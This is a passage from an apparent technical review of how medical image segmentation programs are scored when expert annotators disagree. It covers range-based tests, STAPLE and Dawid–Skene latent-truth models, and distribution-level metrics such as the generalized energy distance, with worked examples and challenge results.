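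The (n − 1)/(n + 1) rule requires that there be no ties, which is reasonable to assume for distances but not for grades or yes-or-no decisions. Suppose half of all experts would answer yes to a question and half no. A random panel of four will include both answers seven times out of eight, and in those cases either answer from the machine falls inside the range.

### Larger panels and careless experts

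The range widens as the panel grows. If experts' answers follow a normal distribution, the gap between the lowest and highest averages 1.1 standard deviations for two experts, 2.1 for four and 3.1 for ten, according to Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()*. The gap never levels off. *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025) shows that it grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of answers, for samples of up to 1,000.

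The test therefore gets worse at detecting systematic error as the panel grows. A program that always reads 1.5 standard deviations too high would fall inside the range of four experts 24% of the time, compared with 60% for a fifth expert. With ten experts the figures are 50% and 82%. With 39 they are 93% and 95%, so the test would barely distinguish the biased program from a good one.

Small panels have a different problem, which is that their ranges vary a lot by chance. For four experts, the range averages 2.06 with a standard deviation of 0.88, so one panel's range can easily be twice as wide as another's even when the doctors are equally skilled.

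A careless expert can do more damage than either. If the radiologist who read 12 millimetres had typed 21, the range would run from 9 to 21, and a program that reported 20 would pass. For outlines, the shortcut uses only the largest distance between experts, so one outline drawn far to the left of the others also permits larger errors at the top and bottom.

### Trimmed ranges and tolerance intervals

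One remedy is to drop the lowest and highest answers and use the range of the rest. By the same ranking argument, another expert's answer falls inside this trimmed range with probability (n − 3)/(n + 1). That is only 20% for a panel of four, and it takes nine experts to get back to 60%.

A tolerance interval estimates the range that would contain a stated share of all such experts' answers, including those of experts who are not on the panel. For normally distributed answers, it is the panel's mean plus or minus a multiple of the panel's standard deviation. *Confidence and Tolerance Intervals for the Normal Distribution* (Proschan, 1952) distinguishes intervals that contain the stated share on average from those that contain at least that share with a stated confidence. An interval that contains 95% of answers on average is a 95% prediction interval, which will contain the next expert's answer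 95% of the time.

The table applies these methods to the four nodule readings, with and without the typing error. All widths are in millimetres.

| Method | Readings 9, 10, 11, 12 | Readings 9, 10, 11, 21 | How often it should contain another expert's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full range | 9 to 12 | 9 to 21 | 60% |
| Trimmed range | 10 to 11 | 10 to 11 | 20% |
| 95% prediction interval | 5.9 to 15.1 | −7.0 to 32.5 | 95%, if answers are normal |
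| Tolerance interval for 95% of answers, with 95% confidence | 2.3 to 18.7 | −22.7 to 48.2 | at least 95% for 19 panels in 20, if answers are normal |

The trimmed range ignores the error completely, while the intervals based on the standard deviation include negative widths, which no nodule can have. Even without the error, the tolerance interval is too wide to be useful. GlobalSpec's *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* gives its multiplier as 37.7 standard deviations for two observations, 6.4 for four and 3.7 for eight. Four answers are very little evidence of how widely experts in general disagree. The raw range looks more precise only because it comes with a weaker guarantee. A 60% prediction interval from the same readings runs from 9.1 to 11.9, almost exactly the raw range.

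The shortage of experts is more obvious without the assumption that their answers are normally distributed. The range of four experts' answers has a 1.4% chance of covering at least 95% of all experts' answers, and raising that chance to 95% takes 93 experts. In an example from NCSS's *Tolerance Intervals*, a manual page for statistical software, the table for a sample of heights gives distribution-free limits for up to 75% of the population, and the entries for 80% and above are blank.

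Few evaluators can recruit 93 experts, but they can often estimate the spread by pooling expert differences from many cases. *Clinical evaluation of AI-assisted muscle ultrasound for monitoring muscle wasting* used only three observers to measure a thigh muscle in intensive-care patients. By combining their differences across patients, it put the limits of agreement at 8.2% above and below the observers' mean. Proschan gives the formula to use when the standard deviation is already known from earlier data. If many earlier nodules had shown it to be 1.29 millimetres, as in the four readings, the 95% interval would shrink from 5.9–15.1 to 7.7–13.3 millimetres. Pooling is only valid if experts vary by about the same amount on every case. That assumption would be badly wrong for the skin lesions described earlier, where annotators matched closely on some images and not at all on others.

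Trimming outlines requires ranking them from most central to most extreme. *Probabilistic Inclusion Depth for Fuzzy Contour Ensemble Visualization* (Wu, Klötzl and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that ranks them by containment. For each outline, software calculates the average share of its area that lies inside the panel's outlines, and the average share of their areas that lies inside it. The smaller figure is the outline's depth. Suppose four experts draw outlines with the same centre and areas of 90, 100, 110 and 300 pixels. The largest contains all the others, but on average only half of it lies inside the panel's outlines, so its depth is 0.50. The others, from smallest to largest, have depths of 0.75, 0.81 and 0.84. The central half of the panel is the two outlines with the greatest depth, those of 100 and 110 pixels. The trimmed range is the band between the area they share and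 the area that either covers.

A band like this is still a hard test if the machine's whole edge has to lie inside it. Even with the untrimmed band from four experts, another expert has only a 60% chance of being inside at any one place on the edge. If the edge varied independently at ten places, the chance of being inside at all of them would be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. Reporting the share of the edge that lies inside is more informative than a pass or fail for the whole edge and, unlike a single distance, also shows where the machine departs from the panel.

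### Answers that no expert would accept

All of these ranges treat values between expert answers as acceptable. That is usually right for a nodule's width, since a doctor who read 9 millimetres and one who read 12 could both accept 10.5. But suppose a scan shows two suspicious spots, 20 and 60 millimetres below the skin, and two radiologists each choose a different one for biopsy. A program that recommends 40 millimetres would be at the exact centre of their range, but it would send the needle into healthy tissue. If four radiologists split two and two, trimming would leave the range unchanged, and a tolerance interval would be centred on 40.

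The same thing can happen with outlines. Suppose expert A marks a tumour of 1,000 pixels, and expert B marks the same tumour plus a separate 200-pixel spot nearby. A program marks the tumour and half of the spot. Its outline includes everything both experts marked and nothing that neither marked, so it is inside the band. Its Dice score is 0.95 with A and 0.96 with B, higher than the 0.91 between A and B, so the program would also do well on a test of interchangeability. But neither expert would treat half of the spot, because A considers it healthy and B considers all of it cancerous.

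An evaluator can guard against such compromises by also measuring the distance to the nearest expert's answer. The biopsy program's spot is 20 millimetres from each radiologist's, which is too far, whereas a width of 10.5 is half a millimetre from two of the four readings. The evaluator has to set a separate limit for this distance. A program could stay within that limit by copying the most careless member of the panel, so the check works only alongside a trimmed range or a similar safeguard. A program that gives one answer must still choose between the two spots, though a model that produces several outlines could show both.

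## Can the hidden right answer be worked out from the experts' answers?

When an evaluator uses the range of expert answers, a careless expert has as much influence as a careful one. An evaluator who knew how reliable each expert was could weight their answers by reliability and estimate the right answer itself. But evaluators usually measure reliability by comparing an expert's answers with the truth, which nobody knows here.

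Latent-truth models estimate the truth and the raters' reliability together. Many build on the model that Dawid and Skene proposed for errors in patient records (*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, 1979). They tried it on ratings from five anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients' fitness for surgery.

In this model, each category has a frequency π, the share of patients who truly belong to it. Each rater has a table of error rates θ, with a row for each true category and a column for each possible answer. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, explain how these combine. If J raters give a patient the ratings y₁ to y_J, the probability of that set of ratings is

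P(y₁, …, y_J) = Σₖ πₖ · θ₁(k, y₁) · … · θ_J(k, y_J)

For each category k, the formula multiplies the category's frequency by the probability that every rater would answer as they did if k were true. It then adds these products, because nobody knows which category is true.

Dawid and Skene fitted the model with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which they called "slow but sure". It alternates between two steps until the estimates stop changing. The first step uses the current error rates to estimate how likely each category is for each patient. The second uses those probabilities to recalculate the error rates.

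### Three readers and 1,692 chest X-rays

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, applied a model of this kind to men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers independently recorded whether each man's X-ray showed thickening of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. With only two categories, two numbers describe each reader. Sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the truth is yes, and specificity is the probability of answering no when the truth is no.

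The estimated sensitivities were 0.77, 0.64 and 0.75, and the specificities were 0.989, 0.965 and 0.990. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had thickening. The last column of the table shows what these estimates imply for each pattern of answers.

| Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Number of men | Probability of thickening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes | 34 | over 0.99 |
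| yes | no | yes | 19 | 0.99 |
| yes | yes | no | 12 | 0.95 |
| no | yes | yes | 11 | 0.95 |
| yes | no | no | 23 | 0.27 |
| no | no | yes | 21 | 0.27 |
| no | yes | no | 59 | 0.06 |
| no | no | no | 1,513 | 0.001 |

A majority vote treats the three single-yes patterns alike. In the model, a single yes from reader 2 counts for much less than one from reader 1 or 3, because reader 2 raises false alarms about three times as often. The model also estimates that about 91 men have the condition, compared with 76 by majority vote, because some of the men with a single yes probably have it.

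The estimates of the readers' skill are much less certain than they may appear in the table. Reader 2's sensitivity has a standard error of 0.171, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.98. Only about 90 of the 1,692 men have the condition, which is too few to estimate sensitivity precisely.

### STAPLE step by step

Warfield and colleagues applied this approach to segmentation in 2004 with STAPLE. It treats each pixel as a separate case, and a rater votes yes by including that pixel in their mask.

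The algorithm needs a prior f, the probability that a pixel belongs to the object before the raters' markings are considered. The original version sets f to the average share of the image that the raters marked. The algorithm also needs a starting sensitivity p and specificity q for each rater, which users often set to a high value such as 0.99.

The first step estimates the truth at each pixel. It calculates two quantities:

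a = f × (for each rater: p if they marked the pixel, 1 − p if they did not)

b = (1 − f) × (for each rater: 1 − q if they marked the pixel, q if they did not)

The probability that the pixel belongs to the object and the raters vote as they did is a, and the probability that it does not belong and they cast those same votes is b. The probability that the pixel belongs to the object, given the votes, is W = a/(a + b).

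Suppose the prior is 0.3. Three raters have sensitivities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and specificities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, and they vote yes, yes and no. Then

a = 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.0648

b = 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0028

W = 0.0648/0.0676 = 0.96

If the first rater had voted no and the other two yes, the count would still be two to one, but W would be only 0.56. The first rater's vote matters most because that rater is the most reliable of the three.

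The second step updates each rater's sensitivity and specificity. The new sensitivity is the sum of W over the pixels the rater marked, divided by the sum of W over the whole image. If W sums to 300 over the image and to 225 over the pixels that rater 3 marked, rater 3's new sensitivity is 225/300, or 0.75. The new specificity is the sum of 1 − W over the pixels the rater left unmarked, divided by the sum of 1 − W over the whole image.

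The algorithm then returns to the first step. With rater 3's sensitivity at 0.75 and everything else unchanged, W for the example pixel falls from 0.959 to 0.951, because a "no" from a more sensitive rater is stronger evidence. The two steps repeat until the values settle. Warfield and colleagues also account for the tendency of neighbouring pixels to belong to the same object, which the basic calculation ignores.

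STAPLE outputs a probability for each pixel, so someone has to choose a cutoff to turn the probabilities into a mask. Wahid and colleagues used 0.95 for the C3RO consensus outlines, and the example pixel falls just above that cutoff. *Automated hippocampal segmentation algorithms evaluated in stroke patients* used 0.999 to build a "virtual ground truth" from six programs' masks. That cutoff would exclude the example pixel. It would also exclude a pixel marked by all three raters in the example, because that pixel's probability is only 0.995.

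### Why the models need assumptions

With R raters and two possible answers, there are 2R + 1 unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each rater, and the frequency of the condition. The data are the shares of the 2ᴿ possible vote patterns, which must add up to one, so they supply only 2ᴿ − 1 independent numbers. Two raters give three numbers for five unknowns, so infinitely many solutions fit equally well. STAPLE fixes the frequency in advance, but that still leaves four unknowns.

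The model needs at least three raters, whose answers give seven numbers for estimating seven unknowns. It then reproduces the X-ray counts almost exactly, but this is no evidence that it is right, because it has one adjustable unknown for each number. A fourth rater would provide six spare numbers to test the fit.

Even with enough raters, two opposite solutions fit equally well. The X-ray counts could also mean that 94.6% of the men had thickened pleura and all three readers nearly always missed it. In this second solution, each reader's sensitivity is one minus their specificity in the first, and their specificity is one minus their sensitivity in the first. To rule it out, the evaluator has to assume that the readers are better than chance, meaning that their sensitivity and specificity add up to more than one.

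The models also assume that raters make independent errors on cases with the same true answer. If reader 1 was always right, readers 2 and 3 both raised false alarms on the same 11 men, whereas independent errors would produce only one or two such cases. The model rules this out only by assuming independence, but readers 2 and 3 could have made the same errors if they had trained together. Walter and Irwig note that reader 2's poor results could come from lower accuracy or different criteria, and that readers 1 and 3 may have made correlated errors.

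Pullin and colleagues point out that on small datasets the EM algorithm often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1. If a rater's specificity is estimated as 1, a single yes from that rater gives yes a probability of 1, whatever the others answered. Pullin and colleagues' software therefore starts from a prior equivalent to about eight earlier ratings per category, 60% of them correct. If the truth were known and a rater had been right on all ten cases in a category, the estimate would be 14.8/18, or 0.82, instead of 1. The prior also favours the solution in which raters are better than chance.

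Finally, the calculation is valid only if a hidden right answer exists, which is doubtful when raters differ over values, but it will produce an answer even if none exists.

### When the answers are measurements

Votes on pixels are a poor way to describe a rater who always draws the boundary 2 millimetres too far out. Warfield, Zou and Wells (2008), in *Validation of image segmentation by estimating rater bias and variance*, therefore developed a version for continuous measurements. Rater i's score for item j is

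sᵢⱼ = τⱼ + βᵢ + εᵢⱼ

where τⱼ is the true score, βᵢ is the rater's bias, and εᵢⱼ is a random error whose variance σᵢ² differs between raters. For an outline, the score at a pixel is its distance from the boundary the rater drew, with a plus or minus sign to show which side it is on.

The algorithm again alternates between estimating the true scores and estimating each rater's bias and variance. To estimate a true score, it subtracts each rater's bias from their reading and averages the results, weighting each rater by 1/σᵢ². Suppose three radiologists measure a nodule as 9, 11 and 14 millimetres, with estimated biases of −1, 0 and +3 and variances of 1, 1 and 4. The corrected readings are 10, 11 and 11, and the weights are 1, 1 and 0.25. The estimate is 10.6 millimetres, compared with 11.3 for a plain average of the original readings.

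Each rater's new bias is the average difference between their scores and the estimated true scores. The new variance is the average squared error that remains after correcting for bias, plus an allowance for uncertainty in the true scores.

Warfield and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial image with ten simulated raters. Five had a bias of +10 and a variance of 100, and five had a bias of −10 and a variance of 50. The method estimated the biases to within 0.004 of the correct values and the variances as 100.2 and 50.1.

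However, the biases in this test cancelled out. If every true score were 10 higher and every bias 10 lower, the raters' scores would be the same. Without outside information, the method therefore can't distinguish biases of +20 and 0 from biases of +10 and −10. It can estimate how the raters differ from one another, but any bias they share becomes part of the estimated truth. Information about likely true scores can help, and it enters the formulas in the same way as another rater's scores.

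The researchers also applied the method to four brain tumours that nine people had each outlined up to three times. The estimated outline was close to the plain average for tumours with a clear edge but differed from it for tumours with an unclear edge. It agreed with the raters somewhat more evenly than the average did, with the standard deviation of its Dice scores at 15% of the mean rather than 17%. This makes it a slightly better summary of the raters, but without an independent record of where the tumours ended, nobody could check whether it was more accurate. On at least one tumour, the estimate also seemed to miss some of the finer shape of the boundary.

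### Does STAPLE do more than count votes?

Van Leemput and Sabuncu, in *A Cautionary Analysis of STAPLE Using Direct Inference of Segmentation Truth* (2014), showed that STAPLE often does little more than count votes. When there are many raters, their individual differences in reliability average out. STAPLE then labels each pixel by the fraction of raters who marked it, using the same cutoff across the whole image.

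The same thing happens with few raters if the image includes large areas on which everyone agrees. Most medical images do, because the organ or tumour fills only a small part of the image. The background gives every rater a specificity close to 1, so a yes becomes very strong evidence while a no remains fairly weak.

For example, suppose five raters each have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.999, and the prior probability that a pixel should be marked is 0.01. If two of them marked the pixel, that probability becomes 0.98, even though three left it out. If only one marked it, the probability is 0.01.

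Van Leemput and Sabuncu tested this on brain scans from 39 people, with manual outlines of ten structures. For each scan, software warped the other people's outlines to fit, giving up to 38 masks that served as "raters". The researchers ran STAPLE on 20 of the scans and looked for the simple vote cutoff that best reproduced its result. The table compares standard STAPLE with a version that ignores all undisputed pixels and assumes that raters are better than chance.

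| Raters | Best cutoff, standard STAPLE | Dice with STAPLE's result | Best cutoff, disputed pixels only | Dice with STAPLE's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 15 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| 37 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.99 |

For standard STAPLE with five raters, a cutoff of 0.30 means that two votes were enough, as in the example above. With 37 raters, about six votes were enough, so the result approached the combined area of all the masks. A reference standard made this way will tend to be too large, and a program that draws accurate outlines could score lower for leaving out tissue that most raters also left out. The amount of background also affects the result, so cropping the images more tightly can produce a different reference standard from the same outlines.

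STAPLE's results differed clearly from a vote count only when there were five raters and the undisputed pixels were excluded, which is also where it was least dependable. Without the better-than-chance assumption, the algorithm failed to find the best solution in 55% of cases with five raters. In 46%, the prior favoured a solution with object and background swapped. The assumption fixed the swapping, but restarting the algorithm from different values still found a better solution in 23% of cases.

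STAPLE also picks a single set of reliabilities and estimates the truth as if they were certain. Van Leemput and Sabuncu instead used an exact formula to average over all possible reliabilities, and searched directly for the most probable mask. With five raters, the masks they found were on average more than 100,000 times as probable as STAPLE's under the same model. Small changes at many pixels can add up to a ratio that large, and Van Leemput and Sabuncu did not report whether the new masks were closer to the manual outlines. Their "raters" were warped outlines, whose errors may differ from those of doctors. Still, most panels have about five members or fewer, so an evaluator who uses STAPLE should at least check whether its mask differs from a majority vote and whether the mask changes with the starting values.

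### Ranking programs with and without the experts

Latent-truth models can also rank programs without any expert labels, by treating the programs themselves as the raters. Bouix, Martin-Fernandez and colleagues (2007), in *On Evaluating Brain Tissue Classifiers without a Ground Truth*, tried this on MRI scans of 40 women. Seven programs labelled every point in the brain as grey matter, white matter, cerebrospinal fluid or background. The researchers ran four of the programs twice, once with one type of image as input and once with two, which gave 11 sets of results.

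They ranked the 11 programs by the Williams index and by overlap with a reference that STAPLE had built from the programs' own results. To check these rankings against human judgement, three experts labelled four small regions in 20 of the scans, and STAPLE combined their labels into a second reference. The table shows how closely the rankings made without experts matched the ranking against the experts' reference on the same regions. The figures are rank correlations calculated from the published ranks, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

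| Tissue | Williams index | STAPLE reference from the programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White matter | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Grey matter | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Cerebrospinal fluid | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The rankings were quite similar. For white matter, STAPLE without the experts put nine of the 11 in the same place and swapped the ones ranked second and sixth. The Williams index did about as well overall, and Bouix and colleagues recommend it for a quick study because it is much faster to compute.

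A good ranking did not mean that the programs had found the right answer. The three experts' labels resembled one another and differed from those of all the programs. Against the experts' reference, the programs scored significantly lower than the experts, and STAPLE's combination of the programs scored below the best single program for each tissue. The researchers concluded that the experts shared some knowledge that the programs lacked. They also warned that a program much better than the rest would look like an outlier, although they thought such a program unlikely in a mature field where programs perform similarly.

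Bouix and colleagues used the experts' reference to check whether the programs made independent errors. They mapped each program's mistakes and measured the distance between pairs of maps, from 0 for identical mistakes to 1 for no mistakes in common. The average was 0.65, which probably means the programs shared many mistakes. Bouix and colleagues found it reassuring because two random maps would be about 0.67 apart, but that figure applies to maps in which half of all points are errors. If two programs each mislabelled 20% of points independently, the expected distance would be 0.89. Shared mistakes would also explain why combining the programs helped so little.

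Independence is probably harder to assume today, because many programs learn from the same data. In *In search of truth*, Giebeler, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) compared six anatomy models on 18 chest scans from four patients, none of which had expert outlines. Five of the six models had trained on the same public dataset, so agreement among those five does not amount to five independent opinions. The researchers used disagreement mainly to decide what to inspect, and looked at structures where a model's outline agreed less than 90%, in overlap or volume, with the part that all six had marked. This revealed some invalid outlines of ribs and vertebrae. Using agreement this way is safer than using it to pick the best model, though it would miss any error that all six models made.

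### Human ratings of AI systems

People who rate the answers of AI systems also differ in strictness and care. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dawid–Skene model to such ratings, with a table of error rates for each rater. It gives each answer an expected credit based on the estimated probability of each label, whereas the usual practice is to use the label that most raters chose. If an answer has a 20% chance of being incorrect, 30% of being partially correct and 50% of being correct, and these labels are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, its credit is 0.65. A system's score is the average credit of its answers.

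The aim is a ranking of systems that changes little when some of the raters are left out. Bonagiri and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench, where 65 people had judged 960 answers from six 2023 language models and pairs of raters agreed only 53% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly ranked the models using only some of the raters, the standard deviation of a model's rank averaged 0.26 under majority vote, 0.22 when they used the Dawid–Skene model to choose a single label for each answer, and 0.20 under StableVal. This improvement is modest, and with all the raters included, StableVal and majority vote ranked the six models in the same order.

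The other three datasets showed no benefit. Two of them included only two systems each, and every method always ranked those the same way. The third had two raters and 39 answers, and StableVal was less stable on it than majority vote (0.59 versus 0.50). This result is not surprising, because with two raters the data cannot determine the raters' error rates without the prior.

A stable method can also be inaccurate, since one that always returned the same ranking would be perfectly stable. In simulations where the researchers knew the true labels, the ordinary Dawid–Skene method had a smaller error in the systems' scores than StableVal in every setting. With only three ratings per answer, even majority vote had a smaller error than StableVal. StableVal did better than majority vote when many raters were unreliable. With 40% of raters deliberately giving bad answers, StableVal's mean squared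 error was 0.0055, compared with 0.0084 for majority vote and 0.0035 for Dawid–Skene. For most purposes, Dawid–Skene looks like the better choice.

Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes independent errors and could obscure genuine minority views. A rater who consistently disagrees with the others gets a high estimated error rate, whether that rater is careless or has noticed something the others missed.

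### Allowing for correlated errors

Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis have tried to relax the independence assumption for measurements. HospiMedica's *Imaging Precision Tool Enables Method Comparison Without Ground-Truth Data* (2026) describes their framework, NGSE-Corr, which ranks measurement methods by precision without a gold standard. It allows for correlated noise between methods applied to the same tumour.

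The researchers tested NGSE-Corr on three methods of measuring how much of a radioactive drug reaches different parts of the body. The patients were computer simulations of men with prostate cancer that had spread to the bones, so the researchers knew the true values and could check the result. With 50 simulated patients per trial, NGSE-Corr ranked the three methods correctly in 91% of trials, compared with about 17% for guessing. It identified the most precise method in 95% of trials.

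These are good results for a fairly small number of patients, although real scans may not fit the simulation's assumptions as closely. Precision also measures only scatter, not bias, so the method ranked most precise could still overestimate the dose in every patient by a fifth.

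## How is a model scored against the whole distribution of expert answers?

Latent-truth models reduce the panel's answers to one estimate. That works if the experts are all trying to draw the same outline, but not if they disagree about which of two things to outline. Suppose a scan shows two separate spots, and half of the experts mark spot A as the tumour while half mark spot B. The average of their masks gives every pixel in both spots a value of 0.5 and resembles none of the masks. The average would be the same if half of the experts had marked both spots and the other half had marked nothing, so someone who has only the average can't tell whether the panel disagreed about where the tumour is or about whether there is one.

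Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2018), in *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images*, give the example of a patch of fur under a sofa that may belong to a cat or a dog. A program that labels each pixel as 50% cat and 50% dog leaves out the fact that all the fur belongs to the same animal.

### Models that draw several masks

Their solution was a model that can produce many different masks for one image. It adds a small random input to the U-Net, a standard segmentation network. For each image, the model calculates a probability distribution over a few numbers (six worked best), draws one set of numbers from it, and feeds them into the end of the U-Net. Each draw produces a new, complete mask. Because the same numbers influence every pixel, a mask can show all of A or all of B instead of a blend.

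During training, a second network takes the image and one expert's mask and finds numbers that would reproduce that mask. Training moves the model's own distribution towards those numbers, so the more common an expert answer is, the more of the distribution it occupies.

Kohl and colleagues tested the model on the LIDC-IDRI chest scans and on photographs of streets. In the photographs, they randomly relabeled five kinds of object, which produced 32 combinations with known frequencies between 0.5% and 10.9%. The model reproduced these frequencies closely, but a group of separately trained networks did not, because each network learned only the most likely version. The street test is more informative because four radiologists per scan are too few to show whether 5% or 20% of radiologists would give a particular answer. On some lung images, the model seemed too unsure whether there was a lesion,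 although the radiologists agreed that there was.

### The generalized energy distance

To score a model like this, an evaluator has to compare one set of masks with another. Kohl and colleagues used the squared generalized energy distance:

D² = 2 × mean d(S, Y) − mean d(S, S′) − mean d(Y, Y′)

S and S′ are two masks drawn independently from the model, Y and Y′ are two drawn independently from the experts, and d is the distance between two masks. The formula doubles the average distance between a model mask and an expert mask, then subtracts the average distance between two model masks and the average distance between two expert masks. The best score is 0.

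For d, they used 1 minus the intersection over union, which is the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover. Two masks of 50 and 40 pixels that share 36 pixels cover 54 in total, so the distance between them is 1 − 36/54, or about 0.33. Two empty masks have a distance of 0, so an empty mask from the model counts as a perfect match with an expert who marked no lesion.

In the example with two spots, the distance between A and B is 1, because they share no pixels. Two experts drawn at random choose different spots half the time, so the mean distance within the experts' masks is 0.5. Three models then score as follows:

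- A model that draws A or B equally often is on average 0.5 from the experts and 0.5 from itself. Its score is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.
- A model that always draws A is also 0.5 from the experts on average, but it never differs from itself. Its score is 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- A model that always draws A and B together shares half of its area with every expert's mask, so it is 0.5 from each of them. Its score is again 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, although no expert would draw this mask.

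The score also depends on how often the model gives each answer. A model that answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time scores 0.18.

The interchangeability test described earlier would not detect the second model's fault. With a large panel and the same distance measure, that model is on average 0.5 from the experts, the same as the experts' average distance from one another, so δ is 0 and the model passes. The energy distance penalises the model because the formula also includes how much the model's own answers vary.

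The number of masks drawn also affects the score. The usual calculation compares each mask in the model's set with every mask in the set, including itself, which makes the set look less varied than it is. In the example, a perfect model would score 0.5 on average with one mask, 0.125 with four and 0.03 with 16. Kohl and colleagues found that the distance fell for every model they tested as they drew more masks, and took this as a sign of better matching. Part of the fall comes from the calculation itself, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same number of masks.

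### Other scores and what they reward

Many researchers also report Dice scores. *Volumetric Directional Diffusion* (Wu, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) defines two. Average Dice is the mean Dice score over all pairs of a model's mask and an expert's mask. Best-match Dice finds the model's mask that best fits each expert's mask, then averages those scores over the experts.

Another approach checks calibration, meaning whether the model's probabilities match the share of experts who marked each pixel. If three of seven experts marked a pixel, the model should give it a probability of about 0.43.

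The table applies these scores to the two-spot example. The model in the last row marks each pixel of A and B at random with probability one half, which produces speckle.

| What the model draws | Energy distance (0 is best) | Average Dice | Best-match Dice | Matches the experts' share at each pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A or B, equally often | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | yes |
| Always A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no |
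| Always A and B together | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | no |
| Both or nothing, equally often | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | yes |
| Random speckle in A and B | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes |

Average Dice is highest for the model that always draws both spots. Calibration doesn't distinguish the first model from the last two. Best-match Dice identifies the right model, but it doesn't measure how often each answer appears. A model that drew A 99% of the time would also score 1.00, as long as B appeared once among its masks.

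A less obvious problem with the energy distance is that it ranks the speckle second, ahead of the model that always draws A, even though half the experts would agree completely with A and none would accept speckle. The speckled masks differ a lot from one another, which lowers the distance. A fairly low energy distance therefore doesn't show that any single mask is usable, so evaluators should also report a measure of the quality of individual masks.

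A stricter version of best-match Dice pairs each expert with a different mask. If two experts marked A and two marked B, and the model drew A three times and B once, the best-match score is 1.00 but the one-to-one score is 0.75. The stricter version helps only when the number of masks is close to the number of experts. With 50 masks and four experts, there are nearly always four suitable masks to pair.

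### Two public challenges

The QUBIQ (Quantification of Uncertainties in Biomedical Image Quantification) challenge scored programs on calibration. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation with Multi-decoder U-Net* (2021), the 2020 edition had seven tasks covering the prostate, kidney, brain growth and brain tumours, with three to seven experts per task. The evaluator averages the experts' masks, separately averages the program's masks, and thresholds both averages at ten levels from 0 to 0.9. Each threshold gives two binary masks, which are compared using a Dice score, and the final score is the mean of the ten Dice scores. The speckle model would get a perfect score because the score depends only on the averages.

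QUBIQ was also very small. *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) counts 150 cases, of which 130 were for training. The other 20 were seven prostate, five brain-growth, four brain-tumour and four kidney cases. The organisers kept the test set private, so *Variational Inference for Quantifying Inter-observer Variability in Segmentation of Anatomical Structures* (2022) compared its method with earlier ones on the five brain-growth cases. The resulting ranking is weak evidence because it is based on only five patients.

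CURVAS, a challenge at the MICCAI conference in 2024, was larger and used several scores. Three radiologists outlined the pancreas, kidneys and liver on 90 CT scans, and seven teams' programs were tested on 60 of them. *Calibration and Uncertainty for multiRater Volume Assessment in multiorgan Segmentation (CURVAS) challenge* (2025) describes the design and results. The radiologists worked by correcting outlines from a program called TotalSegmentator, so they probably agreed more than they would have if each had drawn the organs from scratch.

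The organisers calculated Dice only on the pixels where all three radiologists agreed, so a program's output in the disputed areas did not affect this score. Other measures covered those areas, including calibration error, the gap between how confident a program is and how often it is right. The organisers calculated calibration error against each radiologist separately and averaged the three results.

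That averaging can reward overconfidence. Suppose one radiologist always includes a rim of tissue that the other two leave out. A program that gives the rim a one-third probability of being part of the organ matches the panel exactly. It therefore guesses, with 0.67 confidence, that the rim is not part of the organ. This guess is wrong according to the first radiologist, a gap of 0.67, and right according to the other two, a gap of 0.33 each, so the average gap is 0.44. A program that is certain the rim is not part of the organ has gaps of 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.33, so it gets the better score. The problem disappears if the radiologists take turns being the one who disagrees, which experts with habitual styles don't do.

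For another score, the organisers fitted a normal distribution to the three radiologists' volumes for each organ and measured how far the program's predicted volume was from that distribution. The prediction is a single number and scores best when it equals the radiologists' average, so a program gains nothing by reproducing the spread.

The winning team, MedIG, had the highest Dice (94.6%) and the smallest volume error (8.1 cubic centimetres, compared with 25.9 for the last team). Before training, it used STAPLE to merge the three radiologists' outlines into one, which discards most of the disagreement. BreizhSeg, which trained versions of its program on each radiologist's outlines and on all of them combined, had the best calibration. However, its program was adapted from TotalSegmentator, which had also produced the radiologists' starting outlines. The top three teams did not differ significantly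 on any of the four measures, so CURVAS provides no clear evidence that training on separate expert outlines is better than merging them, at least for large organs on which radiologists mostly agree.

### Results from recent models

Newer models try to reproduce the spread of expert answers more closely, and some also imitate individual experts. In *Disentangling Preference and Ambiguity for Controllable Medical Lesion Segmentation*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) use one random input for the ambiguity of the image and another for the experts' preferences. A user can sample a range of masks or ask for a mask in the style of a particular expert. The two inputs correspond to two causes of disagreement described earlier, unclear evidence and personal habit.

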